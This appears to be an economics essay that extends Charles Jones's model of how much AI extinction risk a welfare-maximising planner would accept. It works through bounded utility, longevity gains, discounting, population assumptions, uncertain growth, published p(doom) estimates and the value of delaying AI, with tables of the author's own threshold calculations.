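People whose utility began to level off at 50 times today's consumption would make practically the same choices now as people whose utility began to level off at 500 times, or never did, so we could not tell them apart by studying wages, insurance or saving. A bounded utility function, which Jones prefers, can therefore still justify accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for a singularity.

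### New goods could raise the limit

Critics of Jones's paper object that today's people and products are a poor guide to how good life could become after a singularity. Economist Philip Trammell develops the objection about new products in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that more horses improve life only up to a limit. They would be right about horses, but a middle-class person today is plausibly better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

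In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over all available goods, and the wellbeing they can get from each good is limited. The overall limit on wellbeing is proportional to the number of truly different goods. A bigger loaf of bread does not raise the limit, since people could already buy two loaves, but a smartphone might. Infinite consumption of today's goods would then be worth less than finite consumption of a wider range of goods.

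Trammell and Jones make the same point about the very rich. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, they suggest that Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos gain nothing from spending more but still benefit when someone invents a new product. Billionaires choose from the same products as everyone else, so we cannot infer the limit from their behaviour either.

Trammell and Jones also try to measure how much life has improved without assuming any fixed utility function. They start from the growth in the value of a statistical life and use interest rates to remove the part that arises because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6 percent a year in current dollars. Adding 1 percent for time preference and subtracting an interest rate of 4.7 percent leaves growth in lifetime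 wellbeing of 2.3 percent a year, which is about a sevenfold increase over the period. A standard utility function gives roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones think a natural explanation for the difference is that new and better goods have raised the limit on wellbeing.

The estimate is fragile. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline, all the gains came before 1980, and wellbeing has since declined by 0.5 percent a year, despite the arrival of personal computers and smartphones. Trammell adds that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. The results are a reason to doubt that the limit is fixed, but they are weak evidence about how fast it rises.

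If AI did raise the limit on wellbeing, the threshold could rise sharply. If it brought infinite consumption and new goods that doubled maximum wellbeing, and those goods would never exist otherwise, the planner would accept a risk of 54 percent with γ = 2 and 51 percent with γ = 3. But people would keep inventing things without AI. If they gained the same seven units of yearly wellbeing from new goods fifty years later than with AI, the threshold with γ = 2 would be 35 percent, and with a delay of twenty years it would be 20 percent (own calculation). The threshold therefore depends on how much sooner AI brings the new goods, and on whether it brings any that people could never have invented.

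### More people, and digital minds

The critics' other objection is that AI could greatly increase the number of minds, including digital ones that can copy themselves. Bounded utility caps each individual's wellbeing but not the number of individuals. Jones's planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, so doubling the number of people at maximum wellbeing has the same effect as doubling the maximum, and the threshold with γ = 2 is again 54 percent. If there were nine digital minds for every human, all counted equally and all at the human maximum, the threshold would be 91 percent (own calculation).

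This result depends on a moral choice that is separate from γ. Growiec and Prettner distinguish a Benthamite planner, who maximises total wellbeing, from a Millian one, who maximises average wellbeing. For the Millian planner, adding minds at the human maximum leaves the ceiling at 7.1 percent. A Benthamite who counts digital minds would also have to reconsider the model's assumption that human extinction has a value of zero, because a world without humans would still have value to that planner if digital minds survived and lived well.

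## Faster growth with longer lives

The thresholds so far assume that a successful AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives. An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. When Jones assumes that it also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the highest extinction risk a planner with γ = 2 would accept rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones told SIEPR that this was "the surprise". In every earlier case with γ = 2 or more and today's range of goods, the planner accepted only small risks, however fast the economy grew.

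Jones's thresholds are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10 percent growth, death rate unchanged | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Why longer lives count for so much

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A lower death rate adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so the planner can weigh one directly against the other. The value of extra consumption, by contrast, depends on the utility function, which has a ceiling if γ is above 1. In his 2025 slides, Jones says more bluntly that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters.

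A stripped-down case shows how this works. Suppose nobody ever gets richer, and each year of life has a fixed wellbeing of u. Total welfare is then u divided by the effective discount rate (D), which includes the death rate. Without AI, D is 2 percent and welfare is 50u. Halving the death rate lowers D to 1.5 percent and raises welfare to 66.7u. The threshold is

1 − 50u / 66.7u = 25 percent

The wellbeing term u cancels, so the extinction risk a planner would accept doesn't depend on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year of consumption. This is why Jones's thresholds for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are both close to 25 percent.

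Longer lives also remove most of the disagreement between Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)*. At 30 percent growth and γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 6.3 percent. That limit drops to 0.0009 percent if life has no value once consumption falls to 1/47,000 of today's level, as *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes. If AI also halves the death rate, the two limits rise to 30 and 25 percent (own calculation).

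### Separating growth from longevity

Jones changes growth and mortality together. Changing them one at a time gives (own calculation, except Jones's figures for γ = 2 and 3 in the first and last rows):

| What AI does | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10 percent | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Halves the death rate, growth stays at 2 percent | 28.4% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
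| Both | 58.6% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2 or 3, longer lives account for nearly all of the high threshold. Under log utility, growth matters slightly more than longevity. Each also makes the other more valuable, because people who live longer see more of the later doublings.

Life expectancy is 100 years in Jones's baseline. For longer lives to be worth as much as 10 percent growth, it would have to rise to 279 years under log utility, but only to 110 years with γ = 2 and 104 years with γ = 3 (own calculation).

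A planner with bounded utility should therefore care a lot about which kind of AI is available. In slides, Jones raises the possibility of focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Suppose a medical AI with no extinction risk could halve the death rate. With γ = 2, the planner would then accept a risk of at most 4.3 percent for a general AI that also raised growth to 10 percent (own calculation). The 29 percent threshold applies only if the longer lives require the dangerous system.

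### How much longer people might live

Halving the death rate extends life more in Jones's model than it would in reality. People in the model face the same risk of death at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them at all ages would delay death by only about eight years. For someone with 40 years left who discounts the future at 1 percent a year, eight more years would justify an extinction risk of up to 13.5 percent, leaving growth aside (own calculation). Raising life expectancy to 200 would require slowing ageing itself, because curing cancer and heart disease would not be enough.

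The gain in lifespan might also come late, since new treatments need trials and then have to reach people. If growth rises to 10 percent at once but the death rate halves only after 20 years, the threshold with γ = 2 falls from 29 to 22.6 percent (own calculation).

Others expect far more than a doubling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life before and after AI is equally good, launching the AI raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below

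1 − m1 / m0

where m0 and m1 are the death rates without and with AI. This comes to 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit is 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is based on valuing the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first, with no discount for how far in the future it comes. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the figure to 44 percent (own calculation).

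Bostrom also doubts that people value extra years equally. He observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, though a person who maximised life expectancy would be indifferent. Some of his models therefore give each extra year less value than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. With that curvature and no discounting, a person would accept a 40 percent risk of death for a doubled lifespan, and 93 percent for Bostrom's 1,400 years (own calculation). In Jones's model, later years lose value only through discounting, so his "same units" argument leaves out possible diminishing returns to years of life.

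### Patience works in both directions

Whether a higher discount rate raises or lowers the threshold depends on γ and on whether people live longer. The next table shows the thresholds for 10 percent growth (own calculations, except Jones's two figures for γ = 2 at a discount rate of 2 percent). The discount rates shown are those without AI, and halving the death rate lowers each by half a percentage point.

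| Effective discount rate (D) | Log, death rate unchanged | γ = 2, death rate unchanged | Log, death rate halved | γ = 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 30% | 15% |
| 3% | 29% | 5.5% | 44% | 22% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 59% | 29% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 85% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |

A discount rate of 5 percent gives the distant future almost no weight. At that rate, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now, as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

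In the columns with an unchanged death rate, patience again raises the threshold under log utility and lowers it with γ = 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* shows the same pattern in its results, but its text states only that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That is true of its log results, but with γ = 2 and 30 percent growth, the acceptable risk in its table falls from 0.0013 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 0.0002 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent.

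Once AI halves the death rate, a more patient planner has a higher threshold for every γ. In the last row of the table above, D falls to zero if the AI succeeds, so welfare is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones avoids infinite welfare by choosing a D of 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. With infinite consumption as well, he gets thresholds of 99.2 percent for γ = 1.01, 91.2 percent for γ = 2 and 91.0 percent for γ = 3. If the death rate did not change, the thresholds would be 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and 0.9 percent for γ = 3.

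The 91 percent comes almost entirely from the lower death rate, not from infinite consumption. Dividing a constant yearly wellbeing by 0.05 percent gives eleven times as much as dividing it by 0.55 percent, and 1 − 1/11 is 91 percent. The main thing to explain is why a half-point drop in the death rate makes the future eleven times as valuable.

### Longer lives or more people

Jones keeps the birth rate constant when the death rate falls, so the population growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After a century the population is 1.6 times as large as it would have been without AI, and after a thousand years it is 148 times as large (own calculation). A planner who hardly discounts the future gives most weight to these later centuries.

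His parameters also allow a stranger reading, in which the planner has no time preference and a D of 0.55 percent means that deaths exceed births by 0.55 percent of the population a year. The population would halve every 126 years without AI and every almost 1,400 years with it (own calculation). On this reading, the planner accepts a 91 percent risk of immediate extinction to slow this decline.

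Jones anticipates the concern about population growth and offers a second example to show that it is unimportant. In this example, the same number of people are born each year, and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles and then stops growing. Without discounting, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The example shows that a high threshold doesn't require endless population growth, but it still relies on a larger population, and its threshold is much lower than 91 percent.

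Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how individual deaths and human extinction each affect the discount rate. If the population stays constant, with a birth replacing every death, a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing has no reason to discount for individual mortality, because someone else will be there to enjoy the future. The planner then discounts only for the risk of extinction. By the same reasoning, this planner gains nothing when people live twice as long and have half as many children.

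The assumption about births therefore matters more than anything else in the mortality case. These are the thresholds for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth when the death rate halves (own calculation, except Jones's 29.0 percent):

| What happens to the population | D = 2% | D = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| It grows half a point faster forever | 29.0% | 91.2% |
| Yearly births stay the same, and it eventually doubles | 21.0% | 34.0% |
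| Births fall and it stays the same size | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The last row would also apply to a planner who maximises average wellbeing, since the number of people makes no difference to the average.

Many people will find the last row hard to accept, because someone whose cancer is cured has gained something even if one fewer baby is born as a result. A planner who counts only people now alive, as Bostrom does, would agree with them. This planner ignores births, so D is time preference plus the death rate. With a time preference of 1 percent, D falls from 2 to 1.5 percent when the death rate halves, and the threshold is again 29 percent. With no time preference, the threshold is 52 percent (own calculation). It cannot get close to 91 percent, because nobody's expected lifespan more than doubles.

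The 29 percent figure therefore doesn't depend on valuing a larger population. The figures above 90 percent hold only for a planner who counts future people, hardly discounts them, and expects AI to permanently increase their number.

The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* objects to Jones's assumption on the grounds that an AI that doubles lifespans could surely raise the birth rate too, especially if digital minds count as people. The post finds that if AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction. In this version of the model, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify accepting near-certain extinction.

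To prevent this, the post makes additional people count for less as the population grows. If value rises with the logarithm of population, the threshold is 36 percent. This figure is unreliable because the post sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's humanity has the same value as extinction. If the value of additional people diminishes more sharply, the threshold is 8 percent and barely depends on population growth. That is close to the 7.1 percent risk that infinite consumption alone would justify.

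### Whether extinction is the same as many separate deaths

The mortality results depend on the assumption that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones admits that many people would reject this assumption, but he justifies it from the individual's point of view, since each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way.

Even a planner who only adds up wellbeing has a reason to reject it. In Jones's model, a disaster that kills 10 percent of people leaves every later generation 10 percent smaller, but real populations can recover. Leigh's lecture treats this as the defining difference between extinction and other disasters, however severe, because extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild as they do after a war or a pandemic.

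Suppose the population returns to its old path after the disaster, closing 2 percent of the remaining gap each year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the certain death of 10 percent of people reduces all future wellbeing by 5 percent, half the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the reduction is 2 percent, a fifth of the expected loss from that chance of extinction (own calculation). Jones's formula already counts the full loss from extinction. Any error in it would come from treating each prevented death as a permanent addition to the population.

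Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion by asking whose interests are at stake. A purely selfish person discounts equally for the risk of their own death and the risk of extinction, because it makes no difference to them whether others die too. Someone who cares about their descendants has some protection against their own death, since their children can live on, but none against extinction. If what matters is passing on one's genes, the protection is only partial, because each child carries half of them.

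*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a higher discount rate can represent a society that dislikes extinction more than the equivalent number of separate deaths. This does not work for an immediate risk, because a higher discount rate makes the planner care less about everything extinction would destroy. With γ = 2, it raises the acceptable risk in the paper's own results.

A simpler approach is to give extinction extra weight directly, though the model doesn't determine what that weight should be. With γ = 2, if the planner counts extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the threshold for 10 percent growth and a halved death rate falls from 29 to 17 percent. If extinction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 3.9 percent. For growth without longer lives, the same weights lower the threshold from 4.9 percent to 2.5 and 0.5 percent, respectively (own calculation).

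In later work on safety spending, Jones first treats extinction like deaths in a pandemic, counting only people now alive, and then adds the welfare of future generations as a separate term. Giving modest weight to a future population of the same size raises his average estimate of optimal spending from 8 to 18 percent of GDP. Future people make safety more valuable in this model because the spending only reduces extinction risk.

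AI could also protect against other causes of extinction, a benefit that avoids the objection entirely. Bostrom mentions that a well-aligned AI could help prevent dangers such as new bioweapons and war. Leigh's lecture cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 17 percent chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The remaining 7 points come to roughly 0.07 percent a year, though Ord's figures include catastrophes that leave survivors.

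Eliminating an extinction risk of that size would lower D by 0.07 percentage points, whatever happened to births. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the threshold would rise from 4.9 to 8.3 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, and from 2.2 to 16 percent at a discount rate of 0.5 percent (own calculation).

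## When the growth rate is uncertain and the danger comes with fast growth

A planner deciding whether to adopt a powerful AI would not know how fast it would make the economy grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner sees an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth. If both outcomes are equally dangerous, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 30 percent under log utility and 2.0 percent with γ = 2. If only the fast-growing world is dangerous, the highest acceptable risk falls to 14 percent under log utility and hardly changes with γ = 2.

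### Average the welfare, not the thresholds

It is tempting to take the threshold for each growth rate and average the two. Under log utility they are 3.4 and 67 percent, which gives a weighted average of 16 percent. That is only about half the right answer. The planner maximises expected welfare, so the averaging has to come before the threshold calculation. With Jones's baseline values, log welfare is 350 without AI, 362.5 with 2.5 percent growth and 1,050 with 30 percent growth. Expected welfare with AI is therefore

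0.8 × 362.5 + 0.2 × 1,050 = 500

and the threshold is 1 − 350/500, or 30 percent (own calculation, like the other thresholds below).

The shortcut of averaging the thresholds fails because each is a percentage of a different welfare total. Sixty-seven percent of 1,050 is a much larger loss than 3.4 percent of 362.5. The shortcut's result is always too low, but the error is tiny when γ = 2. Welfare is then 325 without AI, 327.8 in the slow world and 346.9 in the fast one. The correct threshold is 2.0 percent, and the shortcut gives 1.9 percent.

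With log utility, the planner can also calculate the threshold from average growth alone, because each extra percentage point of growth adds the same 25 units of welfare. Average growth here is 8 percent, and the threshold for a guaranteed 8 percent is the same 30 percent. A planner with γ = 2 would treat the same odds like guaranteed growth of 3.4 percent.

Under log utility, then, a small chance of explosive growth can largely determine how much risk the planner accepts. In the example, the fast world accounts for 93 percent of the expected gain. Even a 1 percent chance of growth at 100 percent a year, with 2.5 percent growth otherwise, would raise the threshold from 3.4 to 9.5 percent under log utility, but only from 0.85 to 0.91 percent with γ = 2. If there is any chance of infinite consumption, the log planner accepts every risk short of certain extinction.

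Surveys of growth forecasts are awkward to use here because they usually report medians, and a log planner needs the mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives results from its expert panel for June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at 5 percent a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. Suppose growth is 5 percent in nine cases out of ten. If it is 10 percent in the remaining case, the log threshold is 20 percent; if it is 30 percent, the threshold is 28 percent. With γ = 2, the corresponding thresholds are 3.4 and 3.5 percent.

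A 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth may be too high. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance on average. Karger and colleagues also cite Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Multiplying the two gives 7 percent. With a 7 percent chance of 30 percent growth and 2.5 percent growth otherwise, the thresholds are 15 percent under log utility and 1.3 percent with γ = 2. Most of the economists would probably consider even a 7 percent chance too high, because their median forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.5 percent growth, with an 80 percent interval for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent.

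### When the fast world is the dangerous one

So far we have assumed that the risk is the same however fast the economy grows. But Jones remarks in his introduction that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the worlds where it raises living standards most. His thresholds do not include this connection.

*The Economics of p(doom)* links explosive growth and extinction as tightly as possible by making both require an AI takeover. Forecasters see a looser link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers an earlier round of the same panel, from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both attributed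 the higher risk partly to governments and society having less time to adapt.

To see how this changes the threshold, return to the 80/20 example. Under log utility, adopting AI raises expected welfare by 150 before counting any risk. The planner can afford to lose that much to extinction and no more. The highest acceptable overall probability is therefore

expected gain / average welfare of the worlds that extinction would destroy

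If extinction is equally likely in both worlds, the denominator is 500 and the planner would accept a 30 percent risk. If it can happen only in the fast world, the denominator rises to 1,050 and the same gain justifies only a 14 percent risk, because every extinction then destroys one of the best worlds.

With γ = 2, the expected gain is 6.6, and the denominator rises from 331.6 to 346.9. The fast world is less than 5 percent better than the average one, so it matters little which of them extinction destroys. The table also includes a case where the fast world is five times as dangerous as the slow one, as in the panel's forecasts for 2100.

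| Overall extinction risk the planner accepts | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both worlds equally dangerous | 30% | 4.3% | 1.99% | 0.77% |
| Fast world five times as dangerous | 20% | 4.1% | 1.95% | 0.76% |
| Only the fast world dangerous | 14% | 3.9% | 1.90% | 0.76% |

Jones's omission therefore matters a good deal for his log results and hardly at all for the bounded ones.

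### Judging the fast world by itself

If the overall risk of extinction is 14 percent, and all of it falls in a world that has a 20 percent chance of occurring, then the risk in that world is 71 percent. A log planner who knew that growth would be 30 percent would accept only 67 percent. With γ = 2, the corresponding figures are 9.5 and 6.3 percent, which is a proportionally wider gap.

| Risk accepted in the fast world | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
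|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged together with the safe slow world | 71% | 19% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Judged alone | 67% | 14% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

The higher figures come from pooling the two worlds into one decision. With γ = 2, the slow world safely provides 2.2 of the 6.6 units of expected gain. A planner who must accept or refuse both worlds together can accept more danger in the fast world, because the slow world's safe gains offset it. If the planner can accept the slow world and refuse the fast one, the slow world's gains are no reason to run the fast world's risk.

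Suppose the risk in the fast world is 8 percent and γ = 2. A planner who must decide without knowing which world it is adopts the AI, because expected welfare is 326.0 with it and 325 without it. A planner who can find out before running the risk keeps the AI if growth will be slow and refuses it if growth will be fast. This raises expected welfare to 327.2, a gain of 2.2 instead of 1.0. This second planner should use the threshold for the fast world alone.

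People may not get to decide at that point. In Growiec and Prettner's decision tree, the takeover comes after the AI's arrival, so people could in principle enjoy the moderate gains and decline the rest. But they argue that competition would push firms and governments to hand over decisions to the AI bit by bit, and that a takeover would be irreversible. If they are right, adopting the AI at all may commit people to the fast world, in which case the pooled figure is the relevant one.

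### How likely people think extinction is

Published estimates of AI risk range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of below 0.01 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 0.38 percent from a group of "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton and more than 95 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, estimate 10 to 25 percent and 10 to 20 percent respectively. On the prediction site Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That estimate may be too low, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival can't be penalized if humanity goes extinct.

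Researchers at AI companies have lately become more outspoken. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

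Surveys give lower numbers than these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one of the questions with a median answer of 5 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had a mean of 16.2 percent. Before the public event, a Harvard discussion of AI risk, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, but that figure reflects who attends such events more than it reflects the risk from AI.

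A planner who gives every researcher's answer equal weight should again use the mean, 16.2 percent, because expected welfare falls linearly as the risk rises. Using 16.2 percent instead of 5 percent makes a large difference. In the 80/20 example, a log planner facing a 16.2 percent risk would adopt the AI if both worlds were equally dangerous, but refuse it if only the fast one were dangerous.

Harford mocks making up a number, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Both criticisms are fair, but anyone who adopts or refuses AI on these grounds is still relying on some probability, even if they don't state it.

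The estimates also need the adjustments described earlier. Some are too high because they cover more than extinction (the researchers' question included permanent disempowerment), and most are too low for a planner who already has the AI. Later risks count for less, so at a discount rate of 2 percent, a 10 percent risk spread evenly between now and 2100 is about as bad as an immediate risk of 5 or 6 percent.

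### Where the verdict changes

Taken at face value, as immediate risks, the estimates imply these minimum growth rates before the planner would adopt the AI:

| Extinction risk | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3% (Metaculus, AI only) | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.7% | never |
| 5% (AI researchers, median) | 2.7% | 4.1% | 10.7% | never |
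| 10% (Hubinger's lower limit) | 3.6% | 9.5% | never | never |
| 16.2% (AI researchers, mean) | 4.7% | 176% | never | never |
| 50% (Hinton, Irving) | 16% | never | never | never |

With log utility, the planner's decision depends almost entirely on the growth forecast. A planner who believes Hinton's risk estimate would need growth that only AI enthusiasts predict, while one who believes the median researcher's estimate would need less than a percentage point above the usual US rate. With γ = 3, the growth forecast hardly matters, because the planner rejects any risk above 2.6 percent. For values of γ in between, growth forecasts and risk estimates both matter. At γ = 2, a planner would reject a 5 percent risk with Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent growth but accept it with 11 percent growth.

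In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A planner with γ = 2 who used the researchers' median risk estimate would agree with that majority unless growth were to exceed 10.7 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast both growth and catastrophe for a world of rapid AI progress, so its forecasts allow a better-matched comparison. If growth reached 5 percent at once and stayed there, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 17.6 percent under log utility, 6.3 percent with γ = 1.5 and 3.2 percent with γ = 2. The panel's 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly to 2100, is equivalent to an immediate risk of 6.1, 5.5 and 5.4 percent respectively. If every catastrophe meant extinction,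 the planner would therefore accept the AI under log utility and at γ = 1.5 but refuse it at γ = 2.

The planner might accept the AI for two reasons. First, the panel counts any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe, so some of its catastrophes may not be extinctions. If those killed only a tenth, a planner with γ = 2 would accept the AI as long as fewer than about 55 percent of catastrophes were extinctions, while the limit with γ = 3 is 16 percent. Second, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. If death rates fell gradually in that proportion and births did not fall, the highest risk a planner with γ = 2 would accept would rise from 3.2 to 6.0 percent, slightly above the risk from the AI.

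For explosive growth, the threshold should be compared with the extinction risk after a takeover. The next table shows this risk, calculated from the illustrative probabilities that Growiec and Prettner matched to each public estimate. The calculation treats later extinction as immediate. The table also shows whether the planner would accept the risk for 30 percent growth with v at 6.

| Public estimate matched | Overall risk in the example | Risk after a takeover | Planner accepts if |
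|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | never |
| Hinton | 48% | 76% | never |
| Bengio | 19% | 75% | never |
| Amodei | 20% | 65% | utility is logarithmic |
| Musk | 15% | 19% | γ is below about 1.4 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 19% | γ is below about 1.4 |
| LeCun | 0.01% | 2% | γ is below about 3.2 |

"Never" here covers γ of 1 or more. The examples for Musk and the superforecasters differ fortyfold in overall risk but have the same risk after a takeover. The superforecasters' overall figure is low only because AI rarely arrives and takes over. If AI had arrived and was about to take over, a planner with γ = 2 would refuse in both examples.

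## When AI can wait: comparing with later, safer adoption

If the planner could have the same AI ten years later with no risk of extinction, the highest risk worth taking to have it now, for growth of 10 percent, would be 6.6 percent under log utility and 1.6 percent with γ = 2 (own calculation). The earlier thresholds of 36 and 4.9 percent are higher because they assume the only alternative to adopting AI now is 2 percent growth forever. Jones mentions this limit in his conclusion, where he writes that it may be best to hold the AI back until the risk can be lowered, and that his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible.

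### A safe AI in ten years

The log case takes four steps:

1. Without AI, welfare is 350. With AI today, and if humanity survives, it is 550, so AI adds 200.
2. If the AI arrives ten years later, the planner discounts that gain at 2 percent a year, which leaves 163.7.
3. Waiting for the safe AI is therefore worth 350 + 163.7 = 513.7.
4. The threshold is 1 − 513.7/550, or 6.6 percent.

Refusing the risky AI now costs this planner only 36 units of welfare, where refusing AI forever would cost 200.

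With γ = 2, the gain from AI shrinks by 4 percent for each year of delay. Half of that comes from discounting. The other half arises because people keep getting richer at the ordinary 2 percent, so the extra consumption matters less to them when it comes. For a safe AI that arrives after T years, the general formula is

threshold = δ* × (1 − e^(−kT)), where k = D + (γ − 1) × g0

Here δ* is the old threshold, which assumes that AI is available now or never. For growth of 10 percent, the formula gives (own calculation):

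| Safe AI arrives after | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.72% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 5 years | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 20 years | 12.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 50 years | 23.0% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Never | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |

A log planner who believed AI researchers' median estimate of a 5 percent extinction risk would wait up to seven years for a safe version, and one who believed the risk was 10 percent would wait up to 16 years. The most extreme log result also disappears, because a log planner with a safe AI ten years away never accepts a risk above 18 percent, however fast the economy would grow (own calculation).

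### The price of a year

The first row of the table shows that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points under log utility, or 0.2 points with γ = 2. In the log case, the delay leaves everyone permanently about 8 percent poorer than they would otherwise have been, a loss of 4 units of welfare out of 550.

Faster growth raises the price, though less than in proportion (own calculation):

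| Growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.13 points | 0.06 points | 0.04 points |
| 5 percent | 0.35 points | 0.13 points | 0.08 points |
| 10 percent | 0.72 points | 0.19 points | 0.11 points |
| 30 percent | 1.3 points | 0.25 points | 0.14 points |
| Upper limit | 2.0 points | 0.28 points | 0.15 points |

These figures assume that waiting a year removes the remaining risk completely. If the AI is still dangerous afterwards, a smaller cut in risk is enough to justify the wait, because there is less to gain from having a dangerous AI early. A log planner who faces a 10 percent risk would wait a year for a cut of 0.55 percentage points.

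For every γ, a more patient planner needs a smaller reduction in extinction risk to justify waiting a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the required reduction is 0.50 percentage points under log utility and 0.10 points with γ = 2 (own calculation). Under log utility, a patient planner would accept more risk than an impatient one if AI were available now or never, but is also more willing to wait if waiting makes AI safer.

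A planner would accept more risk to avoid waiting once we count the deaths that AI could have prevented during the delay. Bostrom puts the present toll from all causes at 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI halved the death rate, as in Jones's longevity case, the planner would accept 1.1 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay under log utility, and 0.64 points with γ = 2. If safe AI were ten years away, the highest acceptable risk from adopting AI now would rise to 10.3 and 5.8 percent, respectively (own calculation). With γ = 2, most of the loss from waiting would then come from deaths and very little from lost consumption.

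### Waiting for gradual progress

Safety work is more likely to reduce the risk gradually than to remove it on a known date. The planner should therefore keep waiting as long as the next year's reduction in risk outweighs the benefits lost by waiting that year. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used similar reasoning to weigh the danger of launching an AI against the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

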